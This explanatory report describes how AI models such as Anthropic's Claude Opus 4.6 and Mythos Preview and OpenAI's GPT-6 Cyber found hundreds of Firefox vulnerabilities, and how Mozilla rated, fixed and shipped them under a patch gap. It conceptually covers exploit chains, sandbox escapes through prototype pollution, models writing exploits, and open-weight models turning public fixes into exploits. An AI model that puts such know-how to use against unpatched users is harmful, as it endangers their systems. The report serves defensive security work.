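# The 81 high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities found with GPT-6 Cyber, and how Mozilla fixed them

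## How Firefox security bugs are reported, rated and fixed

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, and announced that its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes all 81 as high severity, the second highest of Mozilla's four ratings. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that Mozilla itself assigned that rating and began adding fixes to Firefox soon after the reports arrived.

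### Why a browser is hard to defend

Nearly every page a user opens sends the browser JavaScript code to run, along with images, fonts, video and sometimes 3D graphics, and the browser has to process all of it within a fraction of a second. Most other software takes its input from a few familiar places, but a browser takes it from any site on the web, including sites that attackers have set up or broken into. Many people are exposed to this risk. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at 200 million.

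Mozilla's programmers wrote a large part of Firefox in C++ because it is fast, but the language leaves memory management to the programmer. A program has to reserve memory, use it and then release it, and C++ doesn't guarantee that these steps happen in the right order. Memory-safety bugs are mistakes in how a program manages its memory. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. In a use-after-free, it keeps using memory after releasing it.

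A use-after-free is a bug in which a program keeps using a pointer, a stored address, after the memory at that address has been released for reuse. The memory may by then hold something else, just as an old cloakroom ticket may match a peg that now holds somebody else's coat. The result is usually a crash. The bug becomes a security problem when an attacker can influence what is put in that memory, because the browser then treats the attacker's data as its own. In the worst case, the attacker can make the browser run code of the attacker's choice. Working code or input that achieves such an effect is called an exploit.

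Mozilla has written some newer parts of Firefox in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most errors of this kind, but Firefox still contains a lot of C++.

### Processes, the sandbox and exploit chains

Browser makers long ago gave up on removing every such bug and designed their browsers so that an attacker should need more than one. Firefox runs as several processes, running programs whose memory the operating system keeps separate. Content processes handle web pages. A single parent process runs the browser's own windows and menus and has the ordinary rights of a program on the user's computer. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, a guide for Firefox developers, also mentions processes with narrower jobs, including a GPU process for graphics and a socket process for network traffic.

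The sandbox restricts a content process's access to the rest of the computer. Code inside it cannot freely read the user's documents or start another program. It has to send a request to the parent process, which checks the request before acting on it. An attacker who takes control of a content process therefore gets whatever that process holds, such as the page on display and the user's login to that site, but does not get control of the rest of the computer.

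To take over the machine, an attacker usually needs an exploit chain, which is a set of vulnerabilities used together. The first lets the attacker run code in the content process. The second lets that code escape the sandbox, typically through a mistake in how the parent process handles requests or a bug in the operating system. The attack needs both, so fixing either one stops it even if the other remains unfixed.

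The second link can also be a flaw in JavaScript rather than a memory error, because part of the parent process runs JavaScript that Mozilla wrote. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes several reports from researchers who escaped the sandbox through "prototype pollution" in that code. A prototype is a template object from which other JavaScript objects inherit properties, and an attacker pollutes it by adding a property that other code then uses. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of patching each case. When its engineers later read the logs of an AI bug hunt, they found many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the frozen prototypes had stopped.

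### The four severity ratings

Mozilla explains its severity ratings at the top of its list of security advisories, the notices describing the vulnerabilities fixed in each release. The table paraphrases Mozilla's criteria, and its examples for critical and moderate are hypothetical.

| Rating | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker can run code and install software while the user does nothing beyond normal browsing | A chain that starts with a web page and ends outside the sandbox |
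| High | An attacker can gather sensitive data from sites in other windows, or inject data or code into them, while the user does nothing beyond normal browsing | A use-after-free in the audio and video playback code, which Mozilla fixed in November 2026 |
| Moderate | The bug would be high or critical, but works only in an uncommon, non-default configuration or after complicated or unlikely steps by the user | A memory error that a page can reach only if the user has switched on an experimental feature |
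| Low | Minor problems such as denial of service, small data leaks or spoofs | A page that makes the browser hang |

Mozilla rates a spoofing bug as high severity if it lets a site fake the signs of a secure connection so well that the user cannot tell. These bugs rank above other spoofs because attackers use them to steal data meant for another site.

The key fits Mozilla's practice only loosely. Its criterion for high is about one site stealing from another, which doesn't obviously cover a memory error in playback code. An earlier wording of Mozilla's *Security Severity Ratings* helps explain the practice. It included "full chains" under critical, meaning attacks that both run code in the content process and escape the sandbox. A single link does less than the whole chain, so a lower rating makes sense. *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind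 Google's Chrome, states explicitly that a full chain is critical and the individual bugs in it get lower ratings.

Mozilla has since stopped using the type of bug to separate its top two ratings, which it labels "sec-critical" and "sec-high" internally. It explained in a mailing list message that people had often assigned sec-critical in contradictory ways. Sec-high can now cover both bugs whose effects stay inside the content process and bugs that escape the sandbox around it into the parent process. Chromium, by contrast, gives memory corruption in the browser process, its counterpart to Firefox's parent process, as an example of a critical bug, so counts of high-severity bugs in the two browsers are not fully comparable.

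These criteria concern what an attacker could do with a bug, and none requires anyone to have attacked Firefox successfully. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outside researchers for reports, likewise offers up to $20,000 for a "potentially exploitable" vulnerability with a critical or high rating. This approach is practical because writing a reliable exploit can take much longer than fixing the bug, and the fix is the same either way. It is also very hard to prove that a memory error is harmless, and an engineer who wrongly concludes that it is leaves every user exposed. As a result, some high-severity bugs probably could not have been exploited, so the number of high ratings in a batch doesn't show how many of the bugs someone could have turned into an attack.

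Mozilla's Bounty Committee decides a bug's rating for bounty purposes, with help from engineers who work on the affected code. Mozilla also invites researchers to take part in the discussion.

### From report to public record

Suppose a researcher has a small web page that makes Firefox use freed memory whenever it loads. An input like this, which reliably triggers a bug, is called a test case. The researcher files a report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, and marks it as a security issue. Researchers can also write to a security address. Under Mozilla's policy for security bugs, the people in charge of security then post the information to Bugzilla and restrict access to the entry if the risk warrants it.

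Most of Bugzilla is open to everyone, but outsiders can see only the ID number of a restricted bug, according to Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*. Bugzilla hides the title, the comments, the reporter's name and the list of people following the discussion. Developers may link a restricted bug to a public one, but only people with extra permissions can see the link. Mozilla asks its staff to restrict a security bug when they file it, because outsiders may already have read an open bug by the time someone restricts it.

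In triage, the next step, an engineer runs the test case to confirm the bug, often on a special build of Firefox that halts at the first misuse of memory and records which code was responsible. The engineer also checks whether anyone has already reported the bug, and someone takes on the fix. Any developer who comes across an unrated bug may propose a severity rating under Mozilla's guidelines, and the security team rates the rest. Other labels record the type of bug, with a separate one for escapes into the parent process.

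Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle*, an older page, sets a goal of fixing high-severity bugs within a few weeks, and six weeks at most. The limit takes into account that researchers commonly give a software maker 60 days before they publish what they found, and the fix must also be tested and released in that time.

Developers need some discretion when writing the fix, because Firefox is open source and outsiders read changes as they come in. Mozilla tells developers to leave words such as "security" and "exploitable" out of the message accompanying a change, and not to name the type of bug or the versions it affects. It also tells them to test on their own machines where possible, since anyone can view what is sent to Mozilla's shared test servers. If they have to use those servers, they may bundle the fix with unrelated work or pass it off as a performance improvement.

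A second developer reviews the fix as they would any other change. Most security fixes can then go straight into the code. Mozilla requires a further permission, called sec-approval, only for vulnerabilities in the parent process that a content process can trigger, which are the second link of an exploit chain. Recent mistakes that have reached only Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox, are exempt. The developer who asks for approval answers a short list of questions, including how easily a reader could work out the vulnerability from the patch, which older versions have the same flaw, and how likely the fix is to break something else. The security team goes through the requests daily. Its most common answer is "land whenever", which lets the fix in at once, but it can also hold the fix until shortly before a release or ask for the tests to follow later.

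Landing a fix means adding it to mozilla-central, the main copy of the code, from which Mozilla builds Nightly. The fix is then public, but most users still run a version without it. This interval is commonly called the patch gap, and Mozilla's main defence against it is now to ship fixes quickly. Developers normally add a test with each fix so that they notice if the bug returns, but a test can show an attacker how to trigger the bug. If the vulnerability is unusually hard to work out from the patch, or unusually hard to trigger, the developer withholds the test until the release with the fix has been out for at least four weeks.

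A fix in the main code does not immediately reach the versions people use. Firefox code moves from Nightly to beta and then to the general release. Mozilla also maintains Extended Support Releases (ESR), which get security fixes for longer but few new features. Organisations with many computers tend to prefer these. If the older code has the same flaw, developers copy the fix across, or rewrite it where the code has changed too much. The security team flags every version that the bug affects, and release managers decide which fixes to copy. The two groups also meet weekly to review fixes for beta and ESR. The fix then goes out in the next scheduled version, or in an unscheduled update if the danger is pressing. Since September 2026, the next scheduled version has never been more than about two weeks away.

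Mozilla publishes a security advisory with the release. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), dated 17 November, lists a privilege escalation in a graphics component on Android and the use-after-free in playback code from the table above. Each entry has a CVE number, a title that names the type of bug and the component, a reporter, a rating (high for both) and a link to the Bugzilla entry. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a unique identifier.

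These lists are easy to miscount because Mozilla publishes a separate advisory for each product line, and a vulnerability in shared code can appear in all of them. On 24 March 2026, it issued five advisories: one for Firefox 149, two for different ESR versions and two for its email program, Thunderbird. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), who write for the Firefox security teams, explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group the memory-safety bugs its own people had found under a single CVE, and now lists each one separately. That change would have made the advisories longer even if nobody had found more bugs. They add that software makers have no obligation to assign CVEs to bugs they discover internally, and warn against using CVE counts as a measure of security.

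The reporter field names the person or organisation that Mozilla credits with reporting the bug, but it may not show how they found it. Both entries for Firefox 160.0.1 list the reporter as "Mozilla", which could mean an engineer who noticed the error while reading code, an automated test that feeds the browser random input, or one of the AI models that Mozilla uses to look for bugs. Similarly, an outside company's name in the field does not show how much of the work a model did.

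The Bugzilla entry would have more of these details, but Mozilla keeps it closed after the release to give users time to update. It usually opens such entries after six months and a couple of further releases, so the discussion of a bug fixed in late October 2026 would become public around the end of April 2027.

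## February to May 2026: Anthropic's models find hundreds of Firefox bugs

Until early 2026, Mozilla's automated search for security bugs in Firefox relied largely on fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and records the ones that make it crash. It can run day and night without any understanding of the code, but this also limits it. Random inputs seldom get past code that first checks whether its input is well formed, and they seldom hit on a long series of steps in exactly the right order. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a post from April 2026, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that some parts of the browser are harder to fuzz than others, which leaves the coverage uneven. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

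Skilled researchers can find bugs that fuzzers miss by reading the source code and working out where its assumptions might fail. This is slow, and few people are good at it. Mozilla has its own team that attacks Firefox, and it also pays outsiders for bug reports. In *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Mozilla's Firefox security team traces its bounty programme back to Netscape's, an early browser company's programme, and describes it as the longest-running of its kind.

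Mozilla had less success with one kind of static analysis, a way of looking for bugs in code without running it. In December 2025 Mozilla published an account of an attempt to trace untrusted data through Firefox across source files. Firefox often determines which function a call will reach only while running, so the analysis tool repeatedly lost track of the data, and the project made less progress than Mozilla had hoped.

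Language models offered a possible way to read code as researchers do, but much faster. Mozilla asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities in high-risk code. The results showed some promise, but there were too many false alarms to use the method widely. Meanwhile, strangers were sending other open-source projects AI-written bug reports, many of them plausible but wrong. Anyone could produce such a report in moments, but checking it was slow and laborious for maintainers. Mozilla conceded in a March 2026 post, *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, that people had good reason to be sceptical of such reports.

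### Claude Opus 4.6 and the first 112 reports

That March post was about a batch of reports that Mozilla found much more useful. They came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late 2025, its Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, so Anthropic turned to Firefox for a harder test. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic did next with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

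The researchers first collected old Firefox CVEs and had the model look for the same bugs in old versions of the code. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but the result was hard to interpret because those bugs might have been in its training data. So Anthropic gave it the current version of Firefox, where it would have to find bugs nobody had reported.

The team began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages and could be studied separately from the rest of the browser. Within twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free bug. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team filed it in Bugzilla with a patch the model had written. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

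Three people checking every bug could not keep up with that. A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic and, after seeing a few more confirmed vulnerabilities, encouraged it to send everything in bulk. Anthropic no longer had to validate each crash or be sure it mattered for security. Part of the checking moved to Mozilla, whose engineers knew the code better and could decide more quickly which crashes were serious. By the end, Anthropic had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and filed 112 separate reports.

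Mozilla classed 22 of the 112 as vulnerabilities. It rated 14 of those high, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026). Several of the high-severity ones were use-after-frees. CyberInsider also lists integer overflows, boundary errors and sandbox escapes, in components including the JavaScript engine, audio and video playback, and the browser storage used by websites.

Only about one report in five was therefore a vulnerability, but Mozilla counted the other 90 as bugs and soon fixed most of them. Some of the less serious findings were failures of assertions, which are checks that programmers put in code to catch situations that should never arise. Fuzzers find many of these failures too, but the model also found kinds of logic error that Mozilla's fuzzers had not found before.

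Mozilla had to pull in several engineering teams to handle the bugs. Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer there, told Axios that the company had mobilised for the "large influx" much as it would for a security incident (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). The first fixes went into the code within hours, and most reached users in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

The Firefox team told Anthropic that the reports were easy to trust because they included a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a proposed patch. A minimal test case contains little beyond what is needed to trigger the bug. An engineer can run it and watch the browser fail without first judging whether the report's argument is sound, so it matters much less whether a person or a model wrote that argument.

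Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the Firefox bugs it had found. The researchers asked it to write exploits that would read and write a file on the target machine. They ran several hundred tests, which cost about $4,000, and the model succeeded in two cases. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed the sandbox and some other protections, so the model had built at most the first step in an exploit chain.

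Anthropic concluded that finding a bug with the model cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, which favoured defenders for the time being. It warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long, and the next model narrowed it within weeks. On 7 April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could both identify and exploit zero-days, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Opus 4.6's two-in-several-hundred result from early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what later models can do.

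### How Mozilla's own pipeline works

After fixing the bugs in Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla started looking for similar ones itself. Its engineers soon found dozens more vulnerabilities, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). They also built a harness, which is software that gives a model code, tools and tests and collects its findings. They built it on top of Mozilla's fuzzing systems, which already ran inputs and detected crashes.

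The first trials were small. Engineers had Opus 4.6 look for ways out of the sandbox, watched it work in a terminal window and adjusted the instructions as they went. Once it was finding bugs reliably, they ran many copies at the same time, each on its own temporary virtual machine.

Mozilla starts each search by pointing the system at particular files or functions, chosen partly on its engineers' judgement and partly on automated signals. It sums up the instruction the model then gets as follows: there is a bug in this part of the code, so find it and build a test case. Often there will be no bug, and a model that only had to give an opinion, rather than build a test case, would probably invent one.

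The harness deals with this by making the model run its test case. For memory errors, Mozilla uses special builds of Firefox that rely on a tool called AddressSanitizer to halt at the first misuse of memory. If the browser doesn't halt, either the suspected bug isn't real or the test case doesn't demonstrate it, and the model can try something else. Suspected bugs that it can't reproduce are dropped. In Mozilla's earlier trials, GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and Mozilla credits the addition of testing with making the method practical. It doesn't say how many false reports still get through.

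A sandbox escape works only from a content process that an attacker has already taken over. To simulate that takeover, Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's source code, so the model doesn't have to find a bug for the first step. The altered code may run only inside the sandboxed process, and the test is whether that process can do damage in the parent process. Fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding sandbox escapes, and Mozilla considers the models' coverage much more comprehensive.

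An automatic check of this kind still works better for some bugs than others. When AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free, there is little doubt that the bug is real. When the parent process trusts a message it should have refused, there may be no crash, so someone has to define what would count as proof. The pipeline's results therefore probably lean towards memory errors, and finding few logic flaws would be weak evidence that Firefox has few.

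The findings then go into shared storage, where Mozilla compares them with known bugs. Duplicates are common when several models, fuzzers and outside researchers examine the same code. Engineers triage the remaining findings and rate their severity, mostly from the type of crash. They generally don't write an exploit, which leaves them more time to find and fix other bugs.

Fixing the bugs took the most people. By early May, more than 100 had contributed code, and others had triaged bugs, tested fixes, run the pipeline or managed the releases. Mozilla described long days over several months. Models can propose patches, as Opus 4.6 had done in February, but in Mozilla's account people wrote and reviewed the patches for this effort. Sylvestre Ledru, a director of engineering at Mozilla, later gave a talk about the experience, *Firefox & security LLM* (Pass the SALT, 2026). According to its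 abstract, models can speed up some security work, but engineers have to review the output and integrate the models carefully into Firefox's existing development process.

Mozilla was also getting more AI-assisted reports from outside, and in March it changed the terms of its bounty. To qualify for a reward, researchers now have to supply a simple, reproducible test case, the same standard that had made Anthropic's reports useful. Mozilla had noticed more duplicates, and more researchers reporting bugs just before its own tools found them. It now reserves seven days for those tools to find a new bug, longer than before, so outsiders who run widely available software on the latest code are less likely to be paid for the bugs they find.

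### The 271 bugs in Firefox 150

Once the pipeline was in place, Mozilla could swap one model for another with little effort. Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that only a handful of organisations could use it, under a programme named Project Glasswing. On 21 April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found.

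Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rated none critical, but by May it was reserving that rating for bugs that someone had publicly disclosed or that attackers were known to be using. A bug that Mozilla's own pipeline found and kept secret would not normally qualify, so the lack of critical ratings is little indication of how severe the bugs were.

Mozilla still grouped internal findings in its security advisories at the time. The Firefox 150 advisory had three such groups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs, for a total of 316. That is 45 more than 271 because the groups also included bugs found through fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Mozilla also broke down all 423 security bugs it fixed in April, dividing 111 of the internal ones roughly into thirds.

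| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

On these figures, the pipeline accounted for about four-fifths of the month's fixes. Mozilla had fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, and more than 60 in each of February and March 2026. Fuzzing and outside reports together still produced more than twice as many fixes as all sources combined had in an average month of 2025, and Mozilla had noticed a marked increase in outside reports.

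It is harder to say how much worse the bugs of 2026 were than those of 2025. Anthropic said its 14 high-severity findings were almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 70. By that measure, Firefox 150 alone had about two and a half times as many as all of 2025. But Anthropic also wrote that no month of 2025 had as many as 22 vulnerabilities, while Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 fixes in most months, so the two companies were evidently counting different things. If Anthropic counted CVEs, each of which could cover a group of internal bugs, its total for 2025 is too low for this comparison.

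The increase from 22 vulnerabilities to 271 is also a poor measure of how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the older model for two weeks with its own tools, while Mozilla ran the newer one in a pipeline that its engineers had spent weeks improving, using their knowledge of the code and of which reports were worth filing. Mozilla attributes the change since the previous year to more capable models and better ways of using them, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Separating the two would require testing both models on the same files with the same budget. Mozilla did find that the newer model was better at every stage, from spotting possible bugs to building test cases and explaining what was wrong.

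Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for months after a fix. It made twelve of these public early, from different parts of the browser, because the work had attracted interest and it wanted to persuade other software makers to start doing the same. Mozilla said the selection was somewhat arbitrary, but these are presumably among the more striking examples.

The oldest bug was a 20-year-old use-after-free in the code for XSLT, a language for turning XML documents into web pages. It was one of several high-severity bugs that Mozilla fixed in that component. Another bug, 15 years old, was in the code for the legend element, which puts a caption on a group of form fields. It occurred only when unusual conditions coincided in largely unrelated parts of the browser. A fuzzer would have to produce that combination by chance, and evidently none had.

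A third bug, which did not depend on a memory error, let a content process pass a wallpaper image to the parent process for decoding. This was harmless in itself, but decoding images is complicated, and any flaw in the decoder would have given an attacker a way out of the sandbox. Noticing this requires knowing which process should trust which, a kind of reasoning that Mozilla singled out as difficult to automate. The bug also shows how broadly Mozilla defines a security bug, since the danger depended on a second, hypothetical flaw.

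### Whether the supply of bugs can run out

In Mozilla's April post, Holley concluded that the "defects are finite" and that defenders are entering a world in which they can find them all.

He starts from an old imbalance between browser makers, who have to protect all of their code, and attackers, who need to find only one weak point. When machines could find some bugs but only people could find the rest, attackers with time and money could put months of expert work into a single bug and be fairly sure that no automated search would find it first. Browser makers settled for making attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and even they would use them sparingly.

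Holley believed that Mythos Preview had closed the gap. Mozilla's engineers, who had years of experience with the work of the best outside researchers, had found no kind of bug, however complex, that people could find but the model could not. If every bug is easy to find, attackers gain much less from searching patiently, and defenders can go through the code and fix the bugs.

The argument would fail if better models kept finding kinds of bug that nobody had imagined. Holley thought this unlikely, because Mozilla had not seen a single bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. He attributed this to the way people write software like Firefox, in separate parts that a person can reason about. But he warned that if AI systems wrote more and more of the code, it might grow beyond human comprehension, and its bugs might become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding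 them improved.

The premise about the model's abilities is the hardest to check, because Mozilla could compare the bugs that Mythos Preview found with those that people had found, but it had no list of the bugs that both had missed. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, argued that 271 was better read as a minimum because it came from a first run. Two weeks after Holley's post, Mozilla's engineers also wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's existing bugs and were still searching selected areas of the code.

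Any fixed version of Firefox has a finite number of bugs, but the code changes every day and each change can add new ones. To run out of bugs, Mozilla would have to find them faster than its developers introduce them. It therefore planned to have models examine each change as it enters the code, in addition to searching old files. If that works, Mozilla can clear the backlog of old bugs once, and new ones should rarely reach users. This seems a more realistic goal than a browser without bugs, and it would bring most of the benefit that Holley described.

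Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, accepted that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the bugs and get the fixes to users quickly. Users aren't protected until they have the fixes, and attackers can search the same code. The Next Web pointed out that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview could also carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own. In April 2026 Mozilla had an advantage because few others had access to the model. A defender who gets a comparable model on the same day as everyone else has to act faster than attackers, and that speed depends mostly on people and release schedules.

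In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, security consultant Brian Honan was more impressed that Firefox's layered defences had repeatedly stopped Mythos Preview from exploiting vulnerabilities. The frozen prototypes are the clearest example, since they also block escapes of that kind that nobody has found yet. Such defences are useful even if Firefox never runs out of bugs, and they offer some protection against those that every search has missed.

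Six months later there was still no sign that Mozilla was running out of vulnerabilities to fix. Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 108 high, 52 moderate and seven low, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). This is about half the number in Firefox 150, but Firefox 150 had come four weeks after its predecessor, and Mozilla was now releasing a version roughly every two weeks, so the rate was about the same. Stronger models, wider searches and newly written code could each have sustained that rate, and the totals don't show which did. Holley had set no date, so the figures don't refute him, but they rule out the hope that one thorough search in the spring of 2026 would find nearly everything.

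## June to October 2026: Mozilla speeds up releases and guards its fixes

Each of these fixes also carried a risk, because attackers can study a fix in Firefox's public code before most users have installed it. As the models found more bugs, attackers had more fixes to study. Between July and October 2026, Mozilla began releasing Firefox more often, kept some of its tests private and changed how it lists the bugs it has fixed. At the end of October, it also proposed changing the order in which fixes go out.

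Bobby Holley explained the reasoning in a late October post about the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and most users having installed it. Antipov (2026) summarised the post in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* for the Russian security site SecurityLab. Since February, the Firefox team had been looking for bugs with the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

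Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, so a sevenfold increase would mean about 140 to 210 a month. February and March 2026 were probably well below that, and April was far above it with 423. The figure counts fixes and doesn't measure how many bugs remain. Holley's argument for the effort was that early access to the best models let Mozilla find many deep bugs before attackers had comparable tools.

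### One advisory entry per bug

The sevenfold figure refers to fixes. A count of CVEs would have been different because Mozilla no longer groups the memory-safety bugs it finds itself under a single CVE. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla stopped doing so because the CVE Numbering Rules, which govern how software makers assign these identifiers, might change.

For example, suppose a release fixes 66 vulnerabilities. Outside researchers reported six, and Mozilla found the other 60, which are all memory-safety bugs.

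| Source of the bugs | Bugs fixed | Entries under the old practice | Entries now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reports | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mozilla's own searches | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 66 | 7 | 66 |

The code changes are identical, but anyone who compared the two lists would conclude that Firefox had become more than nine times as buggy.

Real releases are just as easy to misread. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026), a bulletin from the day Firefox 150 came out, covers 41 vulnerabilities in Firefox, although that release fixed 271 found by Mythos Preview alone. Six months later, Mozilla listed 167 for Firefox 159. The October release fixed at least 100 fewer bugs than the April one, but comparing the 167 with the bulletin's 41 makes it look four times as large.

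The new lists are more informative, but a small drawback is that each separate entry names the type of bug and the component, which an attacker could use as a starting point. Mozilla publishes the entries only with the release, so they add no risk before then. After that, the risk is mainly to people who are slow to update.

### How a fix gives away a bug

Anyone can compare Firefox's code before and after a fix. If the new code checks the length of some input before copying it, the old code presumably copied input of any length. A reader who notices this knows where the bug was and roughly what kind of mistake it was, without searching the rest of the browser. Turning that knowledge into a working attack is usually harder, and the attack works only against people who still have the old version.

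Developers have known about this problem for decades, but the threat was limited because, as Antipov notes, an attacker needed considerable skill and had to work fast. Mozilla's neutral descriptions of its security fixes help against a person who is short of time, but much less against a model that can read every change and judge it by its code.

How long the gap lasts depends on what has to happen after the fix becomes public. Silvanovich (2026) breaks patching into stages in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, a post for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. Engineers triage the report, write the fix and test it. Some updates also need approval from another company, such as a mobile network. The update then has to reach users' devices, and sometimes takes effect only after a restart.

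Open-source developers often publish a fix as soon as they have written and reviewed it, so testing, delivery and the restart all fall within the patch gap. Mozilla largely controls the first part of Firefox's gap, from when the fix enters the public code to the release that contains it. After the release, much depends on when people let the browser update and restart.

Keeping the source code of a fix private until release day would hide the flaw from attackers only until then. After the release, attackers can compare the old and new programs without the source, and models are getting better at turning a finished program back into readable code. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has demonstrated this with Mythos on Windows, and they expect models that anyone can download to improve at it too.

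### Releases every two weeks and updates every week

Mozilla's main response was to ship fixes sooner. In July 2026, news sites reported that Firefox would release a new version every two weeks from September, instead of about once a month. *Firefox is doubling its update pace* (Sood, 2026) presented the change as good for security. Sylvestre Ledru, Mozilla's engineering director, confirmed the plan but called it an "experiment" for now, according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026).

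Mozilla has kept to the schedule so far. Firefox 157 came out on 29 September, according to MDN's *Firefox 157 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026), and Firefox 159 followed on 27 October, two versions and four weeks later. Mozilla also began shipping a smaller update in the week between versions. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists 156.0.1, 157.0.1 and 158.0.1, one for each full release, among the Firefox versions in use between mid-September and late October.

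If fixes are ready on random days and each goes into the next scheduled release, the average wait is two weeks on a four-week schedule, one week on a two-week schedule, and three and a half days with weekly updates. These figures leave out testing and apply only if release managers copy the fix forward. A fix that goes through beta as usual takes longer, because beta now lasts about two weeks. Firefox 160, for example, entered beta on 27 October with a planned release date of 10 November.

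Mozilla can protect users much faster than this in special cases. On 17 October it learned that someone had compromised the private keys behind eight certificates from the company eMudhra. An attacker who had those keys and could intercept people's connections could have impersonated websites to them. Mozilla blocked the certificates through OneCRL, a list of revoked certificates that Firefox can receive without a new version or a restart. According to a Mozilla post republished by Mozilla Nederland (2026), the new list reached all users with standard settings less than three hours after the report.

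Most fixes can't be delivered that way. The OneCRL list is data that Firefox can already use, but a fix for a use-after-free changes the program itself, so users need a new version. Even blocking the certificates required a conventional update for the minority of users whose settings might have kept the list from reaching them, so Mozilla included the block in Firefox 158.0.1 on 20 October. The next day it had to release another update for Android because some copies of the browser weren't applying the bundled list immediately after starting.

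The hurried correction illustrates the trade-off between speed and testing, though one case doesn't show that faster releases are less reliable. Testing is meant to catch such problems, but each day of it prolongs the patch gap. Silvanovich's post describes systems that let large software makers fix a few urgent vulnerabilities much faster than usual. Mozilla, however, had to release hundreds of fixes quickly in 2026 and could not treat every one as an emergency.

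### Private tests and checks on new code

Antipov reports that Mozilla also decided to go back to withholding regression tests, which check that a bug stays fixed, until the fix has shipped. These tests may show an attacker how to reach the faulty code, which an attacker with only the fix would still have to work out.

Until the test is added to the public code, the normal automatic checks won't detect the bug if another change brings it back. This small risk seems reasonable for a delay of a week or two, since few changes are likely to touch the same lines in that time, and Mozilla can still run the test privately.

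By late October, Mozilla's developers were also checking new code changes for bugs, as they had planned in May. When they catch a mistake before it reaches a general release, they can fix it in public with little danger, because most users never had the faulty version. If the checks work well, a larger share of Mozilla's security fixes should be this low-risk kind as the backlog of old bugs shrinks. The checks don't catch old bugs already in the release, which accounted for much of what the models had been finding.

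### What GLM 5.3 could do with public fixes

Mozilla's early access to the strongest models gave it a head start only in finding bugs. Once it published a fix, an attacker could use a weaker model to study it. According to Antipov, Mozilla found signs that GLM 5.3 could make use of some fixes for bugs that more powerful models had discovered.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. Anthropic could choose which organisations used Mythos Preview and can withdraw access from a customer who misuses it. Z.ai can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

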